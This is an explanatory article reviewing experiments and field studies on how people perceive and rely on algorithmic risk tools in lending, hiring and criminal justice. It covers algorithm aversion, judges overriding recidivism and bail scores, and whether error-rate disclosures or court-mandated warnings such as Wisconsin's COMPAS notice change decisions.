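The human advisers in these experiments were mostly ordinary participants, so the results don't show whether people would prefer a risk score to an experienced judge or loan officer. Professionals also reacted differently to advice. The 70 US national security workers whom Logg and colleagues tested gave little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm. When given an algorithm's advice, they made less accurate forecasts than laypeople did.

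In the German survey, Rebitschek and colleagues asked people to imagine how many errors algorithms and human experts would make. Across hiring, recidivism and health, they found no general difference between the two estimates. Most scenarios had more than 1,300 answers about algorithms and a similar number about experts, enough to detect differences as small as a few errors per 100. This is fairly good evidence that Germans had no strong general prejudice about whether algorithms or experts are less accurate.

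Expectations differed slightly in particular scenarios. Respondents expected a hiring program to overlook 4.6 fewer suitable applicants per 100 than a personnel manager would. They expected an algorithm to make 1 or 2 more errors of each kind than a human when judging whether someone lives healthily. For recidivism, they expected practically the same number of errors from both.

Respondents were also slightly stricter with algorithms in hiring. They expected a program to miss fewer applicants than a manager would, but they were willing to accept fewer misses from it. A program could therefore make fewer mistakes than a manager and still disappoint people more. Only respondents over 29 were more lenient towards humans.

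### Identical loan assessments

In one loan experiment, people went from no preference to a preference for humans within a single session. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with an assessment of how likely they were to repay. Half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the assessments, and half that a statistical model had. After each case, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid, and they rated the assessment.

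Eight of the ten applicants repaid, but the assessments wrongly rated four of these eight as bad risks, errors here called false positives. In one version, the errors affected two men and two women. In the other, all four affected women, and the men's assessments were all correct.

Participants rated the model lower than the analyst on every question at the end. The gap was 0.27 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.33 for fairness and 0.41 for how well they understood the predictions. It was largest, at 0.53, for whether their own bank should use the analyst or the model. They rated the model as less accurate even though both had the same record, which participants had just watched.

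Before the first error, participants rated the model and the analyst almost the same. Afterwards, they rated the model significantly lower than the analyst on accuracy, fairness and trust. This fits the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, but here the human and the model made identical mistakes, so a difference in performance can't explain the gap.

Mok and colleagues conclude that people judge a model more harshly than a human analyst for biased errors. When the errors affected only women, the model's ratings fell significantly further than the analyst's after the first error. When the errors affected both sexes, the difference wasn't significant. At the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model.

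The evidence that bias widens the gap is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Each version had only about 45 people per group, and a significant result in one version but not the other doesn't prove that the gap differs between them. The applicants also appeared in random order, so the first error came, on average, at about the second case, when most participants had seen too few applicants to recognise a pattern of bias.

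The comments participants wrote at the end suggest that they noticed bias more readily in the model. Among the comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of those about the analyst. Two people who had seen the biased analyst praised the assessments as fair. However, a larger share of the comments about the analyst complained of poor performance.

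### Who normally makes the decision?

People may also judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly because the algorithm is the newer method. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this with 594 people who read about a fictional college. Some read that human officers conventionally screened its applicants, and others that an algorithm did. Both groups read that the conventional method had been in use for ten years, that 85% of comparable institutions used it and that the college depended on it.

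They then read about a test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 former students who had not graduated. Participants rated how serious the mistakes were and how concerned they were about continued use. Tariq and colleagues averaged the two ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. Their second experiment, with 605 people, was about a company that tests loudspeakers, where the tester missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

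| | Human made the mistakes | Algorithm made the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity, college** | | |
| Humans are the convention | 4.23 | 5.01 |
| Algorithms are the convention | 4.60 | 4.91 |
| **Severity, loudspeakers** | | |
| Humans are the convention | 4.68 | 5.36 |
| Algorithms are the convention | 4.93 | 5.16 |
| **Would recommend the one that erred, college** | | |
| Humans are the convention | 55% | 11% |
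| Algorithms are the convention | 18% | 19% |
| **Would recommend the one that erred, loudspeakers** | | |
| Humans are the convention | 48% | 6% |
| Algorithms are the convention | 7% | 31% |

At the college, making the algorithm the convention cut the severity gap from 0.78 to 0.31. Most of this came from harsher judgments of the human, who now seemed to be the exception. The human's severity score rose by 0.37, while the algorithm's fell by only 0.10.

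Convention had a much larger effect on recommendations. When humans were the convention at the college, participants were five times as likely to recommend a human who had made a mistake as an algorithm that had made one. When algorithms were the convention, the difference disappeared, and in the loudspeaker experiment it reversed. People can therefore consider an algorithm's mistake more serious and still want to keep the algorithm.

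Keeping the conventional method could be sensible. Replacing something a college depends on is costly, and participants may have assumed that a method with ten years of use and an 85% share must work fairly well. They also saw test results for only one method, so they had to guess how the other would perform. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities. Their experiments show that people's reactions depend on what they think is normal, but they don't show how much of this is bias. The researchers also didn't preregister their analyses, and participants read about a fictional college, which is different from being refused a place.

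### When do people prefer AI in general?

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of studies on many kinds of decisions, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. The meta-analysis covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release from MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works.

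The next table shows average preferences in standard deviations, after the researchers removed eight outliers. A positive number means people preferred AI, and a negative number means they preferred humans.

| | Tailoring seen as unnecessary | Tailoring seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Unsurprisingly, people prefer AI when they think it is better at the task. The result on tailoring is more informative because it suggests that people may turn down AI even when they consider it more capable. Results varied a lot within each group. Where both conditions hold, Qin and colleagues predict that 80% of comparable studies would find an average preference between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find a slight preference for humans.

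The condition about tailoring could explain why people want an expert even when they expect an algorithm to be just as accurate. Some Americans in the Pew poll rejected risk scores for parole because they thought every case was different. The German respondents might have agreed, even though they expected a program to make about as many mistakes as an expert in predicting reoffending. So if people prefer a human judge, that isn't evidence that they think the judge makes fewer mistakes.

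However, these averages cover preferences in general and don't isolate reactions to mistakes. Someone can prefer a doctor to an AI before either has made an error.

### Why the results differ

Whether people have seen a mistake seems to matter most. When people hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms, and the German survey found no general difference. Dietvorst and colleagues and Mok and colleagues showed people actual mistakes, and opinions of the algorithm fell further than opinions of humans. The loan experiment is the most direct evidence because the same participants rated the assessments before and after an error.

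Another difference is whether people judge one forecaster alone or choose between two. Logg and colleagues found little sign that considering an algorithm alongside a human makes its weaknesses more obvious. In an experiment with 154 people, participants who could choose their adviser for the weight-guessing task picked the algorithm 75% of the time. Those who received only one kind of advice also relied on it more when it came from the algorithm. In the loan experiment, people reacted more harshly to the model's errors than to an analyst's, although nobody compared the two.

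Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task and showed that it matters more whether people compare the tool with their own judgment or with someone else's. Defendants and borrowers compare it with someone else's judgment, while judges and loan officers compare it with their own. Professionals may therefore resist a tool that the people affected would accept, even if both groups believe it is equally accurate.

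People also consider different practices normal in the two settings, since SCHUFA is the default in German credit decisions but judges traditionally decide in court. If Tariq and colleagues' results carry over, a publicised mistake would turn people against a recidivism tool more easily than against SCHUFA's score.

People can judge algorithms more harshly for either kind of error, since every error in the loan experiment was a false positive and every error in the college experiment was a miss. But outside experiments, the public mostly hears about misses. If people blame a tool more than a judge for misses, agencies that use the tool have a reason to lower its cut-off and accept more false positives, which almost nobody would notice.

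## Do people who receive a tool's advice recognise its mistakes?

Beliefs about a tool's errors matter most when someone has to decide whether to take its advice. A judge may know that a recidivism tool is wrong about a third of the time but not whether it is wrong about the defendant in court. US courts rely on judges to notice such mistakes. In its ruling on the use of the recidivism tool COMPAS in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice about the tool's limitations and told courts to use discretion with each defendant's score (Green and Chen, 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*).

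### Right and wrong advice had the same effect

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 people in the United States to predict whether 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit a crime within two years. Most participants had served on a jury. For each defendant, they read a short description, made a prediction, then saw a computer program's advice and could change their answer. Each time, they also saw a statement that the program was right about 68% of defendants. The researchers built the program to resemble COMPAS, because the formula behind COMPAS is secret.

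Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), 340 of them to match the program's advice. Their agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

From these totals we can work out whether people followed the program more readily when it was right. It was right about 34 of the 50 defendants and wrong about 16, so participants judged 3,502 pieces of right advice and 1,648 pieces of wrong advice. Let x be the number of their predictions that matched right advice, and y the number that matched wrong advice:

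x + y = number of agreements

x + (1,648 − y) = number of correct predictions

The second line holds because anyone who disagrees with wrong advice must be right. Solving for x and y before and after the advice gives these approximate numbers:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 3,502 | 1,648 |
| Disagreed with the program before seeing its advice | 930 | 528 |
| Disagreed afterwards | 749 | 419 |
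| Share of disagreements that disappeared | 19% | 21% |

(The paper's text says that the program expected 18 of the 50 defendants to reoffend, but its table of responses implies 16, which also fits the stated accuracy of 68%.)

When participants disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer about a fifth of the time, whether it was right or wrong. They became slightly more accurate only because the program was right in 64% of the disagreements.

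Participants did have some sense of when to doubt the program. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that they departed from its advice more often in borderline cases, where COMPAS gives a score near the middle of its scale. This was sensible, because tools err more in such cases. But people probably find the same defendants hard to judge, so participants might have disagreed with the program about them anyway.

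The researchers also conclude that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted that a defendant would not reoffend, since people changed their predictions 260 times in that direction and 130 times in the other. But they had more opportunities to change in that direction. Before seeing the advice, they disagreed with 1,149 predictions that a defendant would not reoffend and with only 309 that a defendant would. The advice removed 18% of the first kind of disagreement and 26% of the second, so predictions of reoffending may have been more persuasive.

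In a second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This didn't make them more likely to follow the program, even when it performed best in the early cases. In a third study, participants earned money for correct predictions, which also had no effect. They followed the program more only when they were paid to follow it. Each group had 20 people, though, so the studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

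### When is it a mistake to follow a tool?

Researchers usually call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when a person rejects right advice. Simply counting these cases can be misleading. In the experiment just described, people's final predictions matched wrong advice about 1,229 times, but 1,120 predictions had already matched it before people saw it, so the program can account for a net increase of only 109. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. They can ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did, or compare people who get advice with people who don't.

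Accepting wrong advice isn't necessarily bad judgment. When a person and a tool disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right. If the tool is right in more than half of these disagreements, and the person can't tell which ones, the person will be most accurate by always following it. Participants who did this would have been right 68% of the time instead of 61.6%. They would also have accepted every piece of wrong advice, which is the highest possible over-reliance.

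How often someone follows a tool doesn't show whether they use it well, because overriding it makes a decision more accurate only if the person has information that the tool is probably wrong in that case.

This rule assumes both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A judge who thinks detaining someone unnecessarily is three times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends should detain only people at least 75% likely to reoffend. That judge will reject a lot of advice to detain without thinking the tool has misjudged anyone's risk.

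### Defendants and borrowers

In an experiment by Green and Chen, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases, giving estimates in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers built a tool for each task, with AUCs of 0.66 for defendants and 0.71 for borrowers, about as good as similar tools.

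Participants earned more for better predictions, according to this score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person defaults or breaks the terms of release, and 0 otherwise. If a borrower repays, predicting a 10% chance of default earns 0.99 and predicting a 50% chance earns 0.75.

Green and Chen randomly assigned people to see the advice in different ways. The table shows the average scores of four groups and of the tool. The last row is calculated from the share of defendants who broke the terms (32.3%) and the share of borrowers who defaulted (26.0%).

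| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Advice, with the true outcome shown after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Advice shown along with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the advice | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering "30%" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Advice helped in most groups, but people with advice still did worse than the tool alone. People without advice did worse than someone who always answered "30%". Participants didn't know how common default or misconduct was, so they couldn't have chosen that number with any confidence. Still, the comparison shows that the case descriptions were of little help in predicting outcomes, since even the tools beat the constant answer by only about 0.02.

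People who made their own prediction before seeing the tool's advice did slightly better than those who saw the advice at once, which could mean that the tool's number acts as an anchor for people who see it first. But part of this gain came from learning. Their first predictions were already better than those of people who never got advice, apparently because they had seen the tool's answers to earlier cases.

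Another group was given a form with the tool's prediction already filled in. This should have anchored them more strongly, but they were not significantly more or less accurate than people who simply saw the advice. Groups that matched the tool's prediction more often tended to score better, though this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance for predictions about borrowers.

People who saw the true outcomes as well as the advice were less accurate than people who saw only the advice. After seeing the first outcome, many participants moved towards predictions of 0% or 100%. In the task about defendants, the share of predictions that matched the tool's fell from 42.9% in the first case to an average of 26.4% afterwards. People seem to have tried to guess the outcome instead of estimating its probability, which produces a large error when the guess is wrong.

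#### Could they tell how accurate the tool was?

At the end of the experiment, Green and Chen asked people how accurate they thought the tool was. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 3.1 on average for defendants and 3.3 for borrowers. Each participant had seen a different set of 40 cases, so the tool had done better for some than for others. None of the ten comparisons (five groups in each task) showed people rating the tool higher when it had done better, and three showed them rating it lower.

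Participants were no better at judging their own accuracy than the tool's. People who were more confident in their decisions didn't make better predictions in any group that saw the tool, and in two of the groups judging borrowers they made worse ones.

Green and Chen conclude that people can't reliably evaluate a tool or themselves. The evidence about the tool is weaker than it sounds, because only one of the five groups in each task learned the true outcomes, and the others had no direct way to find out whether the tool had been right. Even people who learned the outcomes had little variation to detect, because everyone in a task used the same tool and its performance varied only with the cases they happened to get. By a rough calculation, chance would typically change its score over 40 defendants by about 0.03, which few people would notice.

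The researchers also tested whether people relied on the tool more when its prediction was closer to the truth. They measured the tool's influence on each prediction a participant made in almost the same way as Logg and colleagues measured the weight people gave to advice. But in most groups, the starting point was the average answer of people who never saw the tool, not the participant's own first estimate. People relied more on better predictions in only one of the ten comparisons, the group that judged borrowers and received explanations. In three of the groups judging defendants, they relied less on better predictions.

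This is also a very demanding test. If a tool gives two similar defendants a 30% risk and only one misses court, its prediction scores 0.51 for that defendant and 0.91 for the other. To know in advance which prediction would score better, participants needed information that the tool lacked, and they had almost none. For defendants, the only extra facts they saw were race and sex.

Participants who simply saw the tool's prediction next to the case accepted its warnings about black defendants much more readily than its warnings about white defendants. When the tool rated a defendant as riskier than people without advice did, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. This gap of 0.38 shrank to 0.07 among participants who had made their own prediction first.

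All these participants were laypeople. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) cautions that such participants aren't representative of experts and make only predictions, not decisions as experts do. Judges also know more about each case, so they have a better chance of noticing when a tool is wrong.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of a risk tool's effect on real judicial decisions. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every arrested person. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. Otherwise the judge didn't see the PSA.

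In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or criminal history. The judge could then release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail.

The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge hadn't seen. The following percentages come from their counts:

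| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge's 75.5% agreement rate with the PSA is weak evidence of heavy reliance, because the judge agreed with it in almost 70% of cases without seeing it. Seeing the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. It slightly changed who had to pay bail and hardly changed how many people had to.

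To find out whether decisions became more accurate, the researchers had to compare false positives, which nobody can observe directly. Randomisation makes this possible:

false positives = people who would behave well on a signature bond − people who got one and behaved well

Each term is a share of all cases. The first term on the right is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups apart from chance, because assignment to the groups was based on case number. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's false positives from the other's.

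Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in misses, false positives or the overall share of wrong decisions. They also found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better at choosing when to override it.

However, the trial can't rule out a modest effect. The same method, applied to the counts that Imai and colleagues published, gives differences in the overall error rate from 1.7 percentage points lower for new crimes to 2.0 points higher for new violent crimes. By a rough calculation, the margins of error are about 5 to 7 points. The analysis also averages over different kinds of defendants. Imai and colleagues saw tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

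In the laboratory, people became more accurate by following the tool more often, even though they showed little skill in choosing when to follow it. This works only if the tool is more accurate than the person. As explained earlier, the PSA's recommendations in Dane County were wrong more often than the judge was, so following them more often would probably not help.

The trial may also understate the printout's influence. The same judge handled cases with and without a printout, and could have learned from the printouts which facts to look for when there was none. Green and Chen's participants seem to have learned from their tool in this way.

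### Virginia judges had other goals

Judges in Virginia often didn't follow a risk tool's advice, but different predictions of risk don't seem to have been the main reason. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines sentencing after the state added risk scores to its guidelines. For people convicted of nonviolent offences who had low scores, the guidelines recommended a sentence without jail or prison. Judges followed this recommendation in 44% of cases. They also kept 16% of people with higher scores out of jail or prison without a recommendation to do so.

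The scores still affected sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar people just above it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

Overall, the tool reduced neither imprisonment nor reoffending. Harsher sentences for high-risk people offset the more lenient ones for low-risk people. The main estimate suggests that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, but most other measures of reoffending showed no clear change.

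If judges had been correcting the tool's mistakes, they should have been more lenient towards people who were less dangerous than their scores implied. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from more detailed criminal records. Among people with the same official score and the same recommended sentence, the second score didn't predict which of them judges treated more leniently. Judges may still have noticed warning signs that neither score included, but this result doesn't support that idea.

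Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score. The tool treats youth as a major risk factor, adding 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less responsible for what they do. A judge can therefore accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still reject the advice.

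Stevenson and Doleac also report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which they take as a sign that judges didn't find the scores useful. Green and Chen cite similar evidence from pretrial decisions in Kentucky and Virginia, where judges often overrode recommendations to release people and came to rely on the tools less.

The judges may have had good reason to lose interest, because even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Such predictions can still rank people better than chance, but a score is little help in predicting what any one defendant will do.

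### Most bail judges made things worse by overriding

In some courts, leniency towards the young isn't a legitimate reason to override a tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm recommends release or detention, and judges often override it.

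Some overrides happen only because a judge is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. For a judge who released 80%, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those people. To estimate how they would have behaved if released, the researchers used data on defendants whom more lenient judges had released, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

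On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm, and about six did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool's advice about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An administrator who checked only how often each judge departed from the advice couldn't have told which judges were skilled.

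Skilled and less skilled judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges detained more low-risk people, but misconduct didn't fall measurably. The skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

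The judges who seem unskilled may be pursuing other goals, as in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too, whatever the law says, and that earlier studies have therefore exaggerated judges' errors. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by analysing defendants separately by age, race, education and severity of the charge, and found similar results. If leniency towards the young explained most of the gap, the gap should have shrunk when they compared defendants of similar age. Age is therefore probably not the main explanation, though other motives could still play a part.

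#### Overrides in lending and hiring

A loan officer can also have information that a credit model lacks, such as how an existing customer has handled money. Green and Chen's participants had no such information, so we can't use their mistakes with loans to judge how well loan officers decide when to override the model.

Banks rarely learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A bank that looks only at the loans it has made could therefore conclude that its officers do no harm when they override credit scores, even if those officers are turning away many good customers.

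Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which found that managers who more often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. But experts don't always misuse their discretion. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), also cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

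### Do beliefs about errors explain what people do?

People who underestimate a tool's errors don't necessarily follow it too often, because whether they follow it depends on how accurate they think it is compared with their own judgment. The Germans in the survey expected about as many errors from human experts as from algorithms. An expert who agreed with them would have no general reason to favour COMPAS's judgment or their own when the two differed, even if they underestimated COMPAS's errors.

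The experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fits this explanation. Participants read the program's error rate with every case, so ignorance of it can't explain why they kept their own prediction in about 80% of the cases where the program disagreed. Nobody told them that their own predictions were right only 60% of the time. They were fairly confident, typically rating their confidence around 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If they thought they were right more often than the program, which was right 68% of the time, it made sense to keep their own predictions. They would then have misjudged their own accuracy rather than the program's.

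Testing this requires measuring beliefs and reliance in the same people, which few studies do. Green and Chen measured both, but they compared each with the tool's actual performance, which can't show whether people who thought the tool was more accurate also followed it more. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment on students, described earlier, suggests that the link between belief and reliance can be weak, because many people bet against the forecaster they expected to do better.

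Some evidence suggests that judges' opinions of risk scores vary. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always consider the score, and 38% said they rely mainly on their experience. One judge commented, "I also don't go to psychics." The survey doesn't show how many errors these judges thought the tool made, or whether the sceptics were better at spotting them.

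Judges also change how much they rely on a tool without any sign that their view of its accuracy has changed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution didn't make the public noticeably safer.

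Algorithmic recommendations can also make judges more lenient. Alex Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the same bank, explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges have less to fear from a mistake when they have a recommendation, because they can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

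Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac something similar, which may explain what happened after the state introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders. The score could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer giving a lenient sentence when they could point to a low score.

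## Does telling people about the errors change their beliefs and decisions?

Rebitschek and colleagues recommend more disclosure about algorithms and better public education. Disclosure can take several forms: a company can publish its tool's error rates, a court can attach a general warning that a tool makes mistakes, and a lender can explain how it arrived at one person's score. A borrower who understands how her credit score was calculated may still not know how often such scores are wrong.

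### One tool, described in five ways

The only accuracy figure available for SCHUFA's old bank score is an AUC of 0.81. The table below shows the same performance in other formats, assuming, as before, two bell curves, a cut-off that makes both error rates equal, and a default rate of 2.1%.

| Format | Description |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 |
| Share of correct predictions | 73% |
| Error rates | The score misses 27% of people who default and wrongly flags 27% of people who don't |
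| Counts of all borrowers | Of 1,000 borrowers, 21 default. The score flags 15 of them and misses 6. It also flags 264 of the 979 who don't default |
| Counts of flagged borrowers | Of 279 people the score flags, 15 default and 264 don't |

Someone who reads only "0.81" could easily think the score is right about 81% of people. The error rates are clearer, but readers who don't know how rare default is can't use them to work out that about 95 of every 100 flagged people would have paid. The counts show this directly. Gigerenzer has argued, based on experiments with medical tests, that people draw such conclusions correctly more often from counts than from percentages.

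A company could also pick the format that makes its tool look best. At the stricter cut-off described earlier, the score turns away only 5 of every 100 reliable customers but misses about 66 of every 100 defaulters. The company could truthfully advertise that the score classifies 94% of borrowers correctly, even though 87 of every 100 people it flags would have paid. A rule that only required companies to publish "the error rate" would let them report the overall rate and leave out how often the people they flag would have paid.

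### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"?

Even the wording of a percentage can influence people. Levin and colleagues found that people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites this result and describes a similar test with AI advice.

In the first of its three experiments, 175 university students classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. The correct answer followed a simple rule based on whether a sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples, and its advice was wrong for 10 of them, all of the same type. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

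Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong, and what they later thought the AI's error rate was. The true rate was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20%.

| What participants read | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes with the AI off | Estimated error rate of the AI |
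|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27.3% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35.0% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% | 22.3% |

People who had read "20% wrong" followed the bad advice less often than people who had read nothing, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the trials with the AI. The two groups that read a percentage didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that it helps to emphasise errors instead of accuracy. Kim and Song, whom the researchers cite, also found no difference between the two wordings. In their experiment, people who read either one were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than people who read no figure.

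The estimates of how often the AI was wrong are more surprising, because people who had read nothing and only watched the AI work came closest to the truth. Their estimates differed from those of the "80% correct" group by almost 13 points, which is too large a gap to be chance, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Some people in the "80% correct" group may have misread the question and entered the share of correct recommendations, which would also explain why that group's estimates varied so much. Still, people who had read "20% wrong" gave no better estimates than people who had read nothing.

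The group that estimated the error rate most accurately made the most mistakes, perhaps because people can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations are wrong.

### The warning that Wisconsin requires

Wisconsin courts use a warning that contains no error rate. The warning originated in the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge ruled out probation partly because risk tools suggested he was very likely to reoffend. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because Northpointe keeps the formula secret.

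In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. According to the opinion, which FindLaw has published, any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits in writing. It must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors.
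- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
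- COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads all this has reasons to be cautious but still doesn't know whether COMPAS is wrong about 5 or 40 people in 100. The court had some figures, since its opinion mentions a 2010 California study that found a value of 0.70, evidently an AUC, for the general recidivism scale.

One justice complained in a separate opinion that the court itself didn't understand COMPAS well enough. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the accuracy of COMPAS.

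Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warning in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 former jurors in the United States to decide whether to grant bail in 50 past cases. The warning changed how likely participants thought defendants were to reoffend and how confident they were, but it didn't change their decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

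The results were essentially the same when the researchers used plain language, so the legal language wasn't the problem. They were also the same when participants learned how inaccurate the predictions are. This is the most direct test of Rebitschek and colleagues' advice for recidivism tools, and it suggests that disclosing the error rate wouldn't have made the Wisconsin warning much more effective.

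People changed their estimates but not their decisions. This can happen because a yes-or-no decision changes only if the estimate crosses the person's threshold. Someone who refuses bail when the risk is above 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 60%.

A general warning also applies equally to right and wrong advice, so it can't help people tell the two apart. If it makes them follow the tool less often, they will reject good advice along with bad. People who predict less accurately than the tool, as most participants in such experiments do, would then make more mistakes.

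The experiment tested laypeople making hypothetical bail decisions, but the court wrote its warning for judges at sentencing. Judges might take the warning more seriously, or they might stop noticing text that appears in every report. A warning would probably have made no difference in Loomis's case, because his judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score.

### Warnings about mistakes that people can see

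Warnings might work better when people can check the advice themselves. The other two experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used the same task with tissue samples, which people can do almost perfectly without help. All participants read that AI can help reduce human error. Some also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and give wrong recommendations.

The second experiment had 198 participants and the third had 243. The third also included a group that read the warning but never received advice from the AI. The table again shows mistakes on the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across its two versions.

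| | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| **Third experiment** | | |
| Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

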